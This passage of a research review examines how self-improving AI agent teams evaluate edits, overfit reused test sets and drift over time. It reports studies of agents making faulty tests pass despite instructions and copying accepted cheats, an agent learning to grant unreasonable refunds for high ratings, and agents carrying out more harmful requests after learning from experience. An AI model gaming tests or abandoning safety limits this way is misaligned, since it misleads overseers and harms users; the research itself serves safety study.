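Edits did better when they targeted the stage with the most failures. To find that stage, the researchers reran each failed question and then gave the model the passage containing the answer. If the passage helped, they checked whether the system had failed to store the fact, failed to retrieve it, or retrieved it and still answered wrongly. In EvolveMem and the original version of AutoResearchClaw, 17 of 28 edits aimed at that stage raised the score by more than the noise, compared with 1 of 42 other edits. This supports tracing failures to their causes before changing anything. However, all 17 successes came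 before the system switched from keyword search to search by meaning, so the advantage may largely reflect finding that one upgrade.

Edits in these two systems broke about 4% to 6% of the questions that had been answered correctly, whether or not the edits targeted the bottleneck. This happened because every question uses the same retrieval settings and prompts. One edit that did target the bottleneck changed how EvolveMem planned its searches. Before the edit, EvolveMem correctly answered "Canada" when asked which country a man named Evan was visiting in May 2023. Afterwards, the memory of Evan's road trip to Jasper no longer reached the model, which replied that it didn't have enough information. Standing rules that a whole team shares carry the same risk.

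Edits made late in a run helped less than early ones. In the original AutoResearchClaw, edits in the first half of a run repaired 8.7% of the LoCoMo questions on average and broke 1.8%. Edits in the second half repaired 1.2% and broke 2.3%. When an unchanged system was retested, 1.1% of the questions went from wrong to right and 1.3% from right to wrong. Across six versions of the methods and three benchmarks, late edits broke at least as many questions as they repaired in 16 of 18 cases. In one MemPro run, the researchers tested every version three times. Of 98 apparent repairs by late edits, only 4 involved a question that the old version got wrong all three times and the new version got right all three times.

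### Three remedies

Fang and colleagues then added three remedies to MemPro:

- **Repeated evaluation.** The software tests every version twice and labels a question fragile if the two results differ. The agent sees these labels, so it can work on failures that recur. The share of its chosen targets that were recurring failures rose from 69% to 90%.
- **Narrowing a harmful edit.** If an edit repairs some questions and breaks others, a separate session sees both groups. It tries to keep the repairs while undoing whatever caused the damage, and it may not write special cases for particular questions. This cut lasting regressions from 2.5 to 1.4 per edit.
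- **Paired acceptance.** The gate ignores fragile questions and counts only repairs and regressions that hold in both tests.

If f is the number of lasting repairs and b the number of lasting regressions, the gate accepts an edit when f is larger than b and

(f − b) / √(f + b) ≥ 1

An edit with four repairs passes if it has one regression (a score of 1.34) but fails if it has two (0.82). A single repair with no regressions scores exactly 1, so the gate is still lenient.

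With all three remedies, MemPro gained about 3 to 5 percentage points over its starting version on held-out questions, which the improvement process did not use. Without them, it gained nearly as much. The table shows the average of these gains, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Version | First experiment | Later comparison, five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified MemPro | 3.79 ± 2.00 (four runs) | 3.24 ± 1.40 |
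| MemPro tested twice, choosing by average score | not tested | 2.59 ± 2.12 |
| MemPro with all three remedies | 3.50 ± 0.29 (three runs) | 4.76 ± 0.84 |

In the later comparison, the remedies did better by about 1.5 points, but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. Results varied less from run to run in both experiments, although three to five runs give only a rough measure of variation. Testing twice was not enough on its own. With the full set of remedies, the editing agent used 375 million tokens in the first run, compared with 132 million for unmodified MemPro.

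Part of the difficulty is that 154 development questions are too few to detect small improvements. If a share ρ of outcomes flips between tests, the noise in one comparison of N questions is about 2√(ρ/N). Detecting a real change of size Δ therefore takes roughly

N ≥ 4ρ/Δ²

MemPro's later steps each added 0.65 to 1.3 points, or one or two more correct answers. At MemPro's flip rates, detecting gains that small would take 2,000 to 12,500 questions, but LoCoMo has only 1,540 of the kind the researchers used.

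### AGORA's 20-problem gate

AGORA, the framework for comparing ways of making team decisions, uses a much smaller test. At the end of each round, the current and revised teams attempt the same 20 problems. Hwang and colleagues wanted to block only clearly harmful changes, so the gate rejects the revised team only if it scores lower than the current one and a score that low would occur at most 30% of the time had nothing changed. For example, if the current team solves 10 problems, a team with the same 50% success rate would solve 9 or fewer 41% of the time and 8 or fewer 25% of the time. The gate therefore rejects the revised team only if it solves 8 or fewer.

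Suppose the team's true success rate is 50%. The gate then reverts about 25% of changes that make no difference. If a change lowers the true rate to 40%, the team still has about a 40% chance of solving at least 9 problems and passing the gate. The more usual 5% threshold would restore the old team only if the changed team solved 5 or fewer problems. It would revert just 2% of changes that make no difference, but it would pass 87% of those that lower the rate to 40%.

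These figures treat the current team's score as exact, but it varies too. Hwang and colleagues report that rerunning the same team changes the outcome of about a third of the problems. If outcomes flip equally often in either direction, the gate reverts about 28% of harmless changes and passes about 42% of harmful ones, rates similar to those above.

Under one of its learning methods, AGORA instead keeps an individual agent's current skill unless the new one does better by a set margin. If the current skill solves 10 problems, the new one must solve at least 12 to replace it. The table compares the two gates, again assuming a true starting rate of 50%.

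| True success rate after the change | Team gate keeps it | Skill gate keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 6% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 60% | 94% | 60% |

With 20 problems, the team gate rarely reverts a good change and the skill gate rarely accepts a bad one, but neither can do both. With 100 problems and a cut-off of 45, a team gate would revert 18% of harmless changes and accept 13% of changes that lower the success rate to 40%. The team gate also tests all of a round's changes together, so it can revert a useful new rule because a harmful new role was added in the same round.

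Another weakness is that the gate compares each revision only with the team just before it. A team that starts by solving 10 problems and loses one per round would pass at 9, 8, 7 and 6. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) prevents this by comparing each new version with an anchor, which is either the starting score or the best score so far in each category of task. A new version must raise the average score by a set margin, and its score in every category must stay within a set tolerance of the anchor.

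One test of the rule used a system that edits its own prompts. Without an anchor, at least one category suffered a serious loss at some point in 13 of 30 runs, even as the average score rose. With an anchor, this happened in none of 30 runs. The losses were not visible in the final versions, so a company that tested only those would have missed them, but customers using the intermediate versions would have noticed. The rule also rejects more changes, including some good ones.

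### How a test set wears out

A gate that reuses the same questions favours changes that happen to suit them. After many rounds, the score on those questions can be far higher than the score on new ones. AGORA uses the same 20 problems for both its gates in every round.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how much reusing the same test questions inflates scores, using small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the software kept the best one if it beat the current version. When every round reused the same 16 questions, final scores on them were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 reused questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

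Hu and Tang found that the exaggeration persisted when the starting instructions were already good. They tested this with one model, on sorting questions by type and on working out what bank customers want.

| Task and size of reused test set | Gain on the reused set | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question types, 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Bank customers, 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Question types, 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
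| Bank customers, 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

These are averages of only four runs, but the 16-question rows show how a team can in good faith report a large gain that it has not made.

The cheapest protection against exaggerated gains is a second set of questions that never influences any decision. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest versions on 64 such questions. The reported gain was then no longer exaggerated on average, and its typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. The extra scoring cost about a tenth as much as the improvement run. An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many real gains, so a company would need a few hundred questions to confirm a small gain.

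A company can also make a test set last longer by hiding it from the agents that propose changes. Hamm and Zhang show that a company can use one set for many decisions if the agents learn only whether each change passed. Over T decisions with at most k acceptances, there are no more than (T + 1)ᵏ possible sequences of passes and failures, which limits how closely the agents can tailor their proposals to the questions. The number of questions needed grows with k ln(T + 1). This guarantee no longer holds if the agents also see the questions, the scores or the failed answers. Hiding the scores made little difference in Park and Choi's sign-up experiment.

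New questions do not help if the test leaves out something important. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers tasks with a time limit. Suppose a program can solve 20 tasks, but none within the limit. The paper proves that a gate that makes no measurement errors can accept ten updates that each raise the measured score by one, while the number of tasks the program could solve with enough time falls from 20 to 10. The paper recommends repeating the evaluation with a larger budget from time to time.

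### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

An ordinary significance test is valid only if the team decided in advance how many questions to use. If the team checks the result after every question and stops as soon as it looks good, the team will accept too many useless changes. An anytime-valid test lets the team stop at any point without raising the error rate.

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) uses a simple version based on betting. The old and new versions answer the same questions, and the test ignores any question that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and, on each remaining question, bets half of what it has that the new version was right. A win multiplies the money by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The software accepts the change if the total ever reaches 20.

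If the new version is no better, it wins at most half of the disagreements, so the bets make no profit on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 to 5%, however often anyone checks. Eight straight wins are enough to pass, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. With one loss, the new version needs ten wins. Two runs of the same team disagree on only about seven of AGORA's 20 problems, so a new version that differed no more than that could win every disagreement and still fail.

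Shawn tested the method by having a separate model edit small models' prompts and reusing the same 40 questions to score the changes. When no real improvement was available, the rule of keeping any higher score accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain on separate questions. The betting test accepted almost no changes, but it can miss part of a real gain. In one experiment where a modest improvement was available, the simple rule gained 18 points and the betting test gained 14.

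The 5% limit applies to each decision, not to the whole run, so a team that tests 100 useless changes could still accept about five. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, limits the total instead, by dividing one error budget among all future tests. If the budget is δ₀, the k-th test may use

δₖ = δ₀ / (3.39 k ln²(k + 1))

These shares add up to δ₀ even if the tests never end. An earlier method, *SGM* (2025), also used a shared budget but needed the maximum number of tests to be set in advance. With a total budget of 5%, Sengupta's first test may use about 3%, but the tenth only 0.026%. If a company combined this budget with Shawn's bets, its first change would need nine straight wins and its tenth 21.

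Sengupta's own gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the average gain that stays valid at every check. It then reduces this bound to allow for the ways an edit can change the work the agent later receives. The gate accepts the edit only if the reduced bound is no worse than a small permitted loss, and otherwise keeps the old version.

The guarantee depends on conditions that may not hold. It requires knowing how strongly an edit can change later work, and the correction for results that drift over time comes from settings where the agent does not cause the drift. An agent that writes its own proposals may also learn to exploit weaknesses in the test. Sengupta therefore calls the safety of the whole procedure an open question. The gate may also reject every change indefinitely. Sengupta left it out of the main software-engineering runs because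 it took too long, so those runs provide no evidence that it works in practice.

Stricter rules for accepting changes do not always produce better systems. Over whole runs, none of the rules that Hu and Tang tested reliably beat keeping the highest scorer. An ordinary significance test with a 5% threshold did much worse on question types, where its held-out gain was 7.4 points lower with one model and 12.3 points lower with another. One possible reason is that a version chosen partly by luck has an inflated score that is hard for later versions to beat on the same questions, so keeping the highest scorer becomes a stricter rule as the run continues. Hu and Tang also note that reusing questions, or picking the best of several candidates before testing it, breaks the guarantee behind tests like Shawn's.

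A company that sets a strict standard for accepting changes should check the changes it rejects as well as those it accepts. It could retest a random sample of rejected changes on a larger set of questions and count how many would have helped.

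## How repeated self-review can drift

An acceptance gate judges one change at a time, but a lasting company may accept hundreds. Drift is the gradual movement of a team's behaviour or standards away from what its owners want, through its own accepted changes. It can happen without an attacker, and each change may look reasonable when the team makes it. Three things can drift:

- **The accuracy of stored lessons.** Notes and standing rules gather mistakes or lose useful detail.
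- **The standard for judging work.** Agents come to accept work that they would once have rejected.
- **Respect for safety limits.** Agents carry out harmful requests that they would once have refused.

Over repeated self-reviews, one aspect of an agent's behaviour can get worse while others stay the same. For example, an agent that compiles a monthly sales report could keep accurate notes on every client's spreadsheet and still become more willing to send one client's figures to another client.

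### How wrong lessons build up

Suppose each review cycle adds q wrong lessons to a team's notes on average and removes a share r of the wrong lessons already there. If the team holds Sₙ wrong lessons after n cycles, then

Sₙ₊₁ = (1 − r)Sₙ + q

The number of wrong lessons stops rising at q/r, when removals match additions. A team that adds one wrong lesson every five cycles (q = 0.2) and removes 5% of its wrong lessons per cycle (r = 0.05) ends up with 4. If it never removes any, it has 20 after 100 cycles, and the number keeps rising. Expiry dates for standing rules would help by raising r.

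A short trial would barely show the difference. After ten cycles, a team that started with no wrong lessons would have 1.6 with removal and 2 without it.

Wrong lessons can also produce more wrong lessons. If a supervisor wrongly believes that all prices should be in dollars, it will reject correct work, and other agents may draw false lessons from the rejections. If each wrong lesson leads to g new ones per cycle, and g is less than r, the total settles at q/(r − g). Raising g from 0 to 0.03 therefore increases the total from 4 to 10. If g is at least r, the total keeps growing.

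These rates are invented, since Yu and colleagues report none for OneManCompany. The model also assumes that the team can recognise a wrong lesson, which requires some evidence against it.

### Notes that lose detail

Carelessly clearing out old notes can do as much harm as keeping wrong ones. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, saw this when they tested Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. With Dynamic Cheatsheet, a model rewrites its whole file of notes after each task. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached without notes.

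This was one case, so it doesn't show how often such collapses happen. But OneManCompany's agents also condense their progress logs into revised working principles, so they could lose detail in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues' method, ACE, keeps each lesson as a separate entry with counts of how often an agent marked it helpful or harmful. A model proposes small additions and edits, and ordinary code merges them into the file, so one bad rewrite cannot erase everything. On AppWorld, agents that updated their notes as they worked averaged 56.1% with ACE and 51.9% with Dynamic Cheatsheet, compared with 42.4% for agents without notes. The researchers withheld the correct answers, but the agents could see whether their code ran.

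On two sets of financial questions, the agents had less information to work from unless the researchers gave them the correct answer after each attempt. The table shows the percentage of questions the agents answered correctly.

| Method | Correct answers supplied? | Labelling financial terms | Financial calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | Not applicable | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Yes | 74.2 | 69.5 |
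| Dynamic Cheatsheet | No | 68.3 | 62.5 |
| ACE | Yes | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| ACE | No | 67.3 | 78.5 |

Notes helped in all four comparisons when correct answers were available, but lowered the score in three of four when they were not. The exception was ACE on calculations, perhaps because a model can partly check its own arithmetic. Keeping lessons as separate entries therefore protects their detail but does not ensure that they are true.

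### When past success teaches the wrong standard

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement with unintended and undesirable results. In one experiment, a customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of simulated requests and remembered what it had done and how customers had rated it. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it the same kind of ten-request test.

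The agent's behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. From then on it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. This was one scenario with one model, but it shows that drift can be abrupt, and a company that rarely tests its agents might miss it for months.

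The ratings came from customers, so the agent had not simply graded itself too generously. An outside check can also cause drift if it measures something other than what the owner wants.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent's memories suggested that some shortcut had worked well before. When a user had been shot, one medical agent only offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The seven models tested behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average with these memories, and in none without them. Because the researchers wrote the memories to make a shortcut tempting, the figure shows how easily past success can mislead a model, not how often it does so in ordinary work.

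### How an accepted cheat spreads

An agent can also adopt lower standards from other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code aimed at particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

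When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code teammates had submitted in the previous round. The software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The label seems to have acted as permission, since agents copied the same cheat less often when it was marked as rejected or had no label. Agents could also learn a working method from the record. Permission mattered even without an example to copy, as 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when Vaid told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

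Stopping agents from copying a cheat was harder than detecting it. An AI reviewer, one of several remedies Vaid tried, approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

| Remedy | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line in the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A note in the record from an honest agent that had stopped work | 96% | 93% |
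| A warning in the team chat about a cheat that had no label | 64% | 21% |
| Warnings from honest agents in networks of 256 agents | 30% | 12% |

The timing of a warning also mattered. In another experiment, 20% of agents still cheated after a chat warning when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when it was already recorded as accepted.

The effect also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. With GPT-5.6 Terra, one accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 17% to 58%. Most of the experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test. In most cases, Vaid planted the first cheat.

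### What this means for retrospectives

A retrospective that saves whatever passed review as an example for later projects could spread cheating in the same way. In OneManCompany, a cheat that fools the supervisor would also look like good work in the retrospective, because it would need few retries and leave no reasons for rejection. If 2% of accepted work contains an unnoticed cheat, a retrospective that saves ten examples has an 18% chance of including at least one cheat, and a retrospective that saves 50 has a 64% chance.

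Saving rejected work as a warning is also risky if agents can see the code, because it gives them a working method to copy. A short description of the mistake would be safer. Vaid has not tested whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops them from spreading.

Written lessons may pass on less cheating than examples do. In one experiment, agents solved a first problem and then moved to a new one with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem, 70% cheated on the new one, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. In the networks of 256 agents, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. One accepted cheat therefore does not necessarily corrupt a company permanently, but a retrospective could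 keep the cheat in use by turning it into a reusable tool or a standing rule.

Vaid recommends having software accept work only after the work passes tests that the agents cannot see, and making sure that warnings from honest agents reach the team before the work is accepted. The experiments support early warnings, but they did not evaluate hidden tests.

### Losing safety limits through ordinary work

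Agents can become less safe even when they learn only from legitimate work. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent attempt ordinary programming problems for three rounds and condense its experience into strategies. They then asked it for harmful software. The agent had refused 99.4% of such requests before learning, but refused 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

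In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on seven models. The agents built up experience from harmless tasks on websites or in simulated homes, then received harmful requests. After learning from a fixed set of experiences, every model carried out more of the harmful requests on all three safety benchmarks. Because all 21 comparisons showed an increase, noise is unlikely to explain the result.

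A longer prompt can change how a model behaves. To rule out length as the cause, Zhao and colleagues replaced the stored experiences with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful web requests that agents carried out when their memory grew as they worked.

| Model | Before learning | With stored experience | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
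| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the experience therefore caused most of the change. Records of successful tasks contain instructions for getting things done but little about when to stop. Agents that retrieved more of these records became even less safe. The rate of harmful actions rose early and stayed high, with no recovery in runs of up to 800 steps.

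Part of the increase may reflect a greater ability to complete tasks more than a greater willingness to act unsafely. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which stored experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the simulated homes, 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, happened mainly because the experience fixed a formatting problem that had stopped the agent from completing the task. An owner would not want to rely on safety that came from such failures.

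Changing how work flows between steps can weaken safety too. Shao and colleagues used software to test different workflows for coding tasks over 20 rounds and keep the best performer. The winning workflow, which produced three solutions and combined them, looked harmless, but the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to select the most detailed solution, which for a harmful request could also be the most dangerous.

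Shao and colleagues' results on tools are less informative about drift. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could build a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where security mattered, such as when unpacking a file archive that might be malicious. Eight models acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. But the study had no comparison group that wrote a new tool each time, so it cannot show that reuse made the agents less safe.

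### How common drift is without an attacker

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 683 papers, many of them about attackers who plant false memories or malicious skills. It cautions that harm under attack does not show how common drift is without an attacker, and proposes measuring the two separately. To measure drift, researchers would let agents learn from ordinary successes, failures and corrections, and would repeat the same safety tests as the agents changed.

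SkillMisevo-Bench shows why attack results should be separated from ordinary drift. Agents first learned skills from a mixture of tasks, then faced new tasks in a clean session. After nine malicious learning tasks, 41.3% of the later tests ended in harm, compared with 16.0% when no learning tasks were malicious. Attack results would therefore overstate ordinary drift if researchers did not subtract this 16.0% baseline. Even the baseline does not measure drift, because it may include harm that the agents would have done before learning anything.

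The experiments by Zhao and colleagues partly answer this objection, since no attacker interfered while the agents were learning. But the agents did harm only when someone later asked for it, and the benchmarks consist of such requests. A company whose clients never ask for anything dangerous might see little difference in daily work. No study here follows a real company of agents long enough to show how often drift happens, and the models in the two main studies of safety loss date from 2025 or earlier.

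### The argument that isolated agents must become less safe

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that no society of agents can continuously improve itself in complete isolation from people while its safety stays unchanged. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents.

Their argument starts with π\*, an ideal pattern of safe behaviour that gives each possible output z the probability it ought to have. Pₜ(z) is the probability that the agents produce z after t rounds of self-improvement. The distance between the two is

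D = Σ π\*(z) log(π\*(z) / Pₜ(z))

This is zero when the agents behave exactly as they should. In an isolated system, no new information about safe behaviour comes in after the start. If Θₜ is the state of all the agents' models and I is the amount of information it contains about π\*, a standard theorem gives

I(π\*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π\*; Θₜ)

The agents can never learn more about safe behaviour than they knew at the start. They can lose some of that knowledge, because each round retrains the models on a limited sample of their own outputs. If a behaviour has probability p, the chance that a sample of N outputs doesn't include it is (1 − p)ᴺ. For example, if one output in 1,000 is a refusal of some rare, dangerous request, a sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no such refusal. Wang and colleagues assume that a behaviour tends to become rarer when neither it nor anything similar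 appears in the training sample. Under this assumption, rare safe behaviours fade over many rounds.

The argument shows a real danger, but it does not prove that an isolated system cannot stay safe. The theorem allows the amount of information to stay the same, so it does not by itself imply any loss. The loss depends on the assumption about missing behaviours, and the formal result is only that isolated systems "typically" become less safe. One remedy Wang and colleagues propose is to compare the agents with their original model from time to time and reset them if they have moved too far. The original model contains no new information from outside, so if this remedy worked, an isolated system could stay about as safe as it was at the start.

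OneManCompany does not meet the assumptions either, because its underlying models stay fixed and a human chief executive can give feedback. Its notes can still make agents less safe, but for the reasons Zhao and colleagues found.

Wang and colleagues ran their own experiment for 20 rounds with agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small model. One system retrained its models and another stored memories. The researchers tested both with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. The average harmfulness of the retrained agents' responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The agents with memories resisted the jailbreaks better, but their answers to factual questions became less truthful more quickly. The experiment cannot show that isolation caused the decline, because it had no comparison system that received outside feedback. The evidence from Moltbook consists of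 selected conversations, such as one in which agents expanded on an invented religion called Crustafarianism.

### Choosing a check for each kind of drift

A check that catches one kind of drift can miss another. For example, sales figures may show that agents have learned the wrong lesson about what customers want, but they won't show that agents have become more willing to leak data.

| What drifts | Outside check | Evidence so far |
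|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of lessons | Measured results | Correct answers made notes on financial questions more useful |
| Standard for judging work | Hidden tests, audits and human approval of rule changes | Reversing an acceptance reduced copying; these studies did not test the others |
| Respect for safety limits | Fixed safety tests | They detect drift; few studies have used them to decide which changes to keep |
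| Any of these | Return to an earlier version | Little evidence about what happens after work resumes |

**Measured results** work best when a company can link them to particular lessons. In Park and Choi's experiment, counting sign-ups kept harmful changes from accumulating on a website. A company could similarly base ACE's counts of helpful and harmful lessons on clients' responses and real test results instead of the agents' opinions.

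The standard for judging work is harder to measure, because the score and the standard can change together. Chen and colleagues advise recording which version of the evaluator produced each score. A company could also keep some old work of known quality and have its supervisors regrade it every few months. If the same work earns higher scores over time, the standard has dropped. None of the studies above tests this.

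Human approval might not catch drift if reviewers see only one change at a time. The workflow that cut refusals to 5.6% looked harmless, so a person who read it would probably have approved it. Reviewers should also see the latest safety results and how far the rules have moved since the last full review. Wang and colleagues propose regular human review of agents' output but have not tested it.

**Fixed safety tests** should include harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. When Zhao and colleagues stored examples of agents refusing harmful tasks, the agents did less harm but also completed fewer harmless tasks. SafeEvolve, a method that repairs or retires unsafe skills, had a similar effect. Chen and colleagues report that it cut harm in later sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%, but success on harmless tasks in those sessions also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%.

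Adding a reminder to the prompt takes less work but is less effective. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision. Its refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

**Returning to an earlier version** is more reliable than deleting a bad lesson, because agents may already have copied the lesson elsewhere. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which eight planted malicious skills led agents to write between 31 and 64 new ones. In another experiment, 80% of attacks through a learned skill still worked after researchers deleted the records the agent had learned it from. To undo such a lesson fully, a company needs saved copies of its notes, rules, tools and workflows from before the lesson appeared. Restoring these copies also discards every good lesson learned since they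 were made, so saving copies often reduces the loss.

Agents that pass a safety test just after the return may learn the bad lesson again if the company has not changed the review process that produced it. Chen and colleagues recommend letting the agents resume learning for a set number of updates and then repeating the same tests.

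## How to measure what each practice contributes

If a company introduces one-on-ones, retrospectives and performance reviews together and its agents do better work six months later, it cannot tell which practice helped, or whether any did. Yu and colleagues have not separated these effects in OneManCompany either. To do so, researchers would have to run many copies of one organisation that differ only in which practices they use.

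### Why a before-and-after comparison fails

Over six months, too many other changes could raise the scores. The model's maker may release a better version, clients may bring easier work, new agents may join, and the notes grow with every project.

Scores can also rise because the model learned the answers in training. In *Frontier Autolab* (2026), a simulated firm made decisions in nine technology eras from 1990 to 2040 and saved its lessons in a playbook after each one. Its scores rose over the eras in every run, but the model could recall much of the real history, so the rise does not show that the playbook helped.

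Scores can change even when an agent has learned nothing. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced EvoPathBench, a simulated trading benchmark, and tested agents twice on the same tasks, with three unrelated tasks in between. An agent that stored nothing between tasks still did worse the second time in 23.6% of cases. Without that agent for comparison, the researchers might have blamed similar drops in other agents' scores on bad lessons.

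A comparison group deals with these problems, but each practice also changes the evidence the others use. A one-on-one may lead an agent to hand in better work, which improves its next performance review. A review may lead to the removal of an agent whose account the next retrospective needed. A retrospective may produce a rule that prevents mistakes a manager would have raised in a one-on-one. A study of one practice in a company that uses all three would therefore partly measure the other two.

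### Eight combinations of three practices

Retrospectives, one-on-ones and performance reviews can each be on or off, which gives eight combinations. To find the effect of retrospectives, researchers compare the average result of the four combinations that include them with the average of the four that don't. The other two practices are equally common on both sides, so they cannot explain the difference. Wang recommends this kind of experiment, called a factorial design, for comparing changes to organisations.

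It would be simpler to start with all three practices and remove one at a time, as Hao and colleagues did with the three levels of Meta-Team's retrospectives. But that can mislead when two practices do the same job. Suppose the success rates were as follows (the figures are invented):

| | No retrospectives | Retrospectives |
|---|---|---|
| No one-on-ones | 50% | 56% |
| One-on-ones | 56% | 57% |

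Either practice alone adds six points, but a company that has both loses only one point by dropping either, so each looks nearly useless. The factorial design would show that each practice adds 3.5 points on average and that their effects overlap.

The effect of one change can also depend on another. In an example from Wang, a team can draft four pieces of work a day, review five and integrate nine, so it finishes four. Doubling its drafting capacity raises output to five. Raising its review capacity to eight alone leaves output at four, but making both changes raises it to eight.

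Researchers must also define what "off" means. Switching retrospectives off should remove both the standing rules and the feedback to individual agents. Post-task reflection should run the same way in all eight groups, because the study doesn't vary it.

### Copies of a whole organisation

The organisations should start as identical copies, with the same agents, instructions, notes, tools and model versions. A computer then randomly assigns each copy a combination of practices. Researchers could prepare 33 different series of projects and give each series to eight copies, one per combination, so that no combination gets easier work.

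The models must not change during the study. A company that offers a model online may update or withdraw it, so open models run on the researchers' own machines are safer. OneManCompany recruits agents from an online market that changes over time. The researchers should save a copy of that market, or an organisation that replaces an agent late in the study might get a better recruit because the market has improved rather than because of its reviews.

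Using one organisation as its own comparison, with retrospectives on for ten projects and off for the next ten, would take fewer resources. However, the rules from the first ten projects would still be in force during the next ten. Deleting them would not fully undo their effects, since agents may already have copied them elsewhere. Reversing the order doesn't help either, because the organisation would have gained experience from ten projects by the time the retrospectives began. Switching a practice off halfway can show how long its benefits last, but not how large they were.

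The series of projects must also be long. OneManCompany cannot remove an agent before its twelfth project, so in a series of 30, a replacement can affect at most the last 18. If replacement raised the success rate by five points from then on, the average over all 30 projects would rise by only three. Detecting a three-point rise instead of a five-point rise takes nearly three times as many organisations.

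Most removals would happen even later, if at all. If reviews are independent, an agent that fails 60% of them has about a 42% chance of being removed within 30 projects. The main comparison should therefore use a test at the end of the series, not the average over the series.

The measured benefit of a practice also depends on the mix of work. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five self-improvement methods on the same 300 tasks from six benchmarks. With GPT-5.4, an agent without learning averaged 45.8%. ACE, which keeps lessons as separate entries, averaged 47.1% when it kept separate notes for each benchmark, but 42.4% when it kept one set of notes for all six and the tasks came in mixed order. A study that used only one kind of project could therefore recommend a practice that would harm a company with varied work.

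### Giving every organisation the same evidence

A practice can produce evidence that a company would not otherwise have. For example, HR might recheck an agent's finished work for a performance review, and other agents could then use the findings. If a study gave this evidence only to the companies with reviews, the measured effect of reviews would include the value of the extra checking.

Wang measured this problem in a simulation without language models. A team chooses one of three working methods in each of 48 rounds. Half of its tasks are one kind and half are another.

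| Working method | Errors on first kind | Errors on second kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Broad | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Specialised | 8% | 46% | 27% |

The team does not know each method's error rate, so it checks samples of work and adopts the method with the lowest estimated rate. Each completed task adds one unit to the team's score, and each error subtracts three. Producing and checking the work also lower the score.

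Some teams always checked equal numbers of both kinds of task. Every eight rounds, other teams tested different checking plans and switched to the one that scored best. In one comparison, the best working method changed halfway through, and the teams that reviewed their plans earned 0.0061 units more per task than those that didn't. But testing the plans also gave the reviewing teams extra results around each review, which they reused when choosing a working method.

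Wang then gave the teams with a fixed plan the same results, at the same times, as the teams that could change plans. The advantage of changing plans fell to 0.0019, with a 95% interval from −0.0002 to 0.0040. About two-thirds of the apparent advantage had therefore come from which results teams saw and when. These teams remembered only the last eight rounds. When teams kept all their evidence, changing plans still showed a benefit after the same correction. Wang added this control after seeing the main results, so the findings from it should be tested again in a new experiment.

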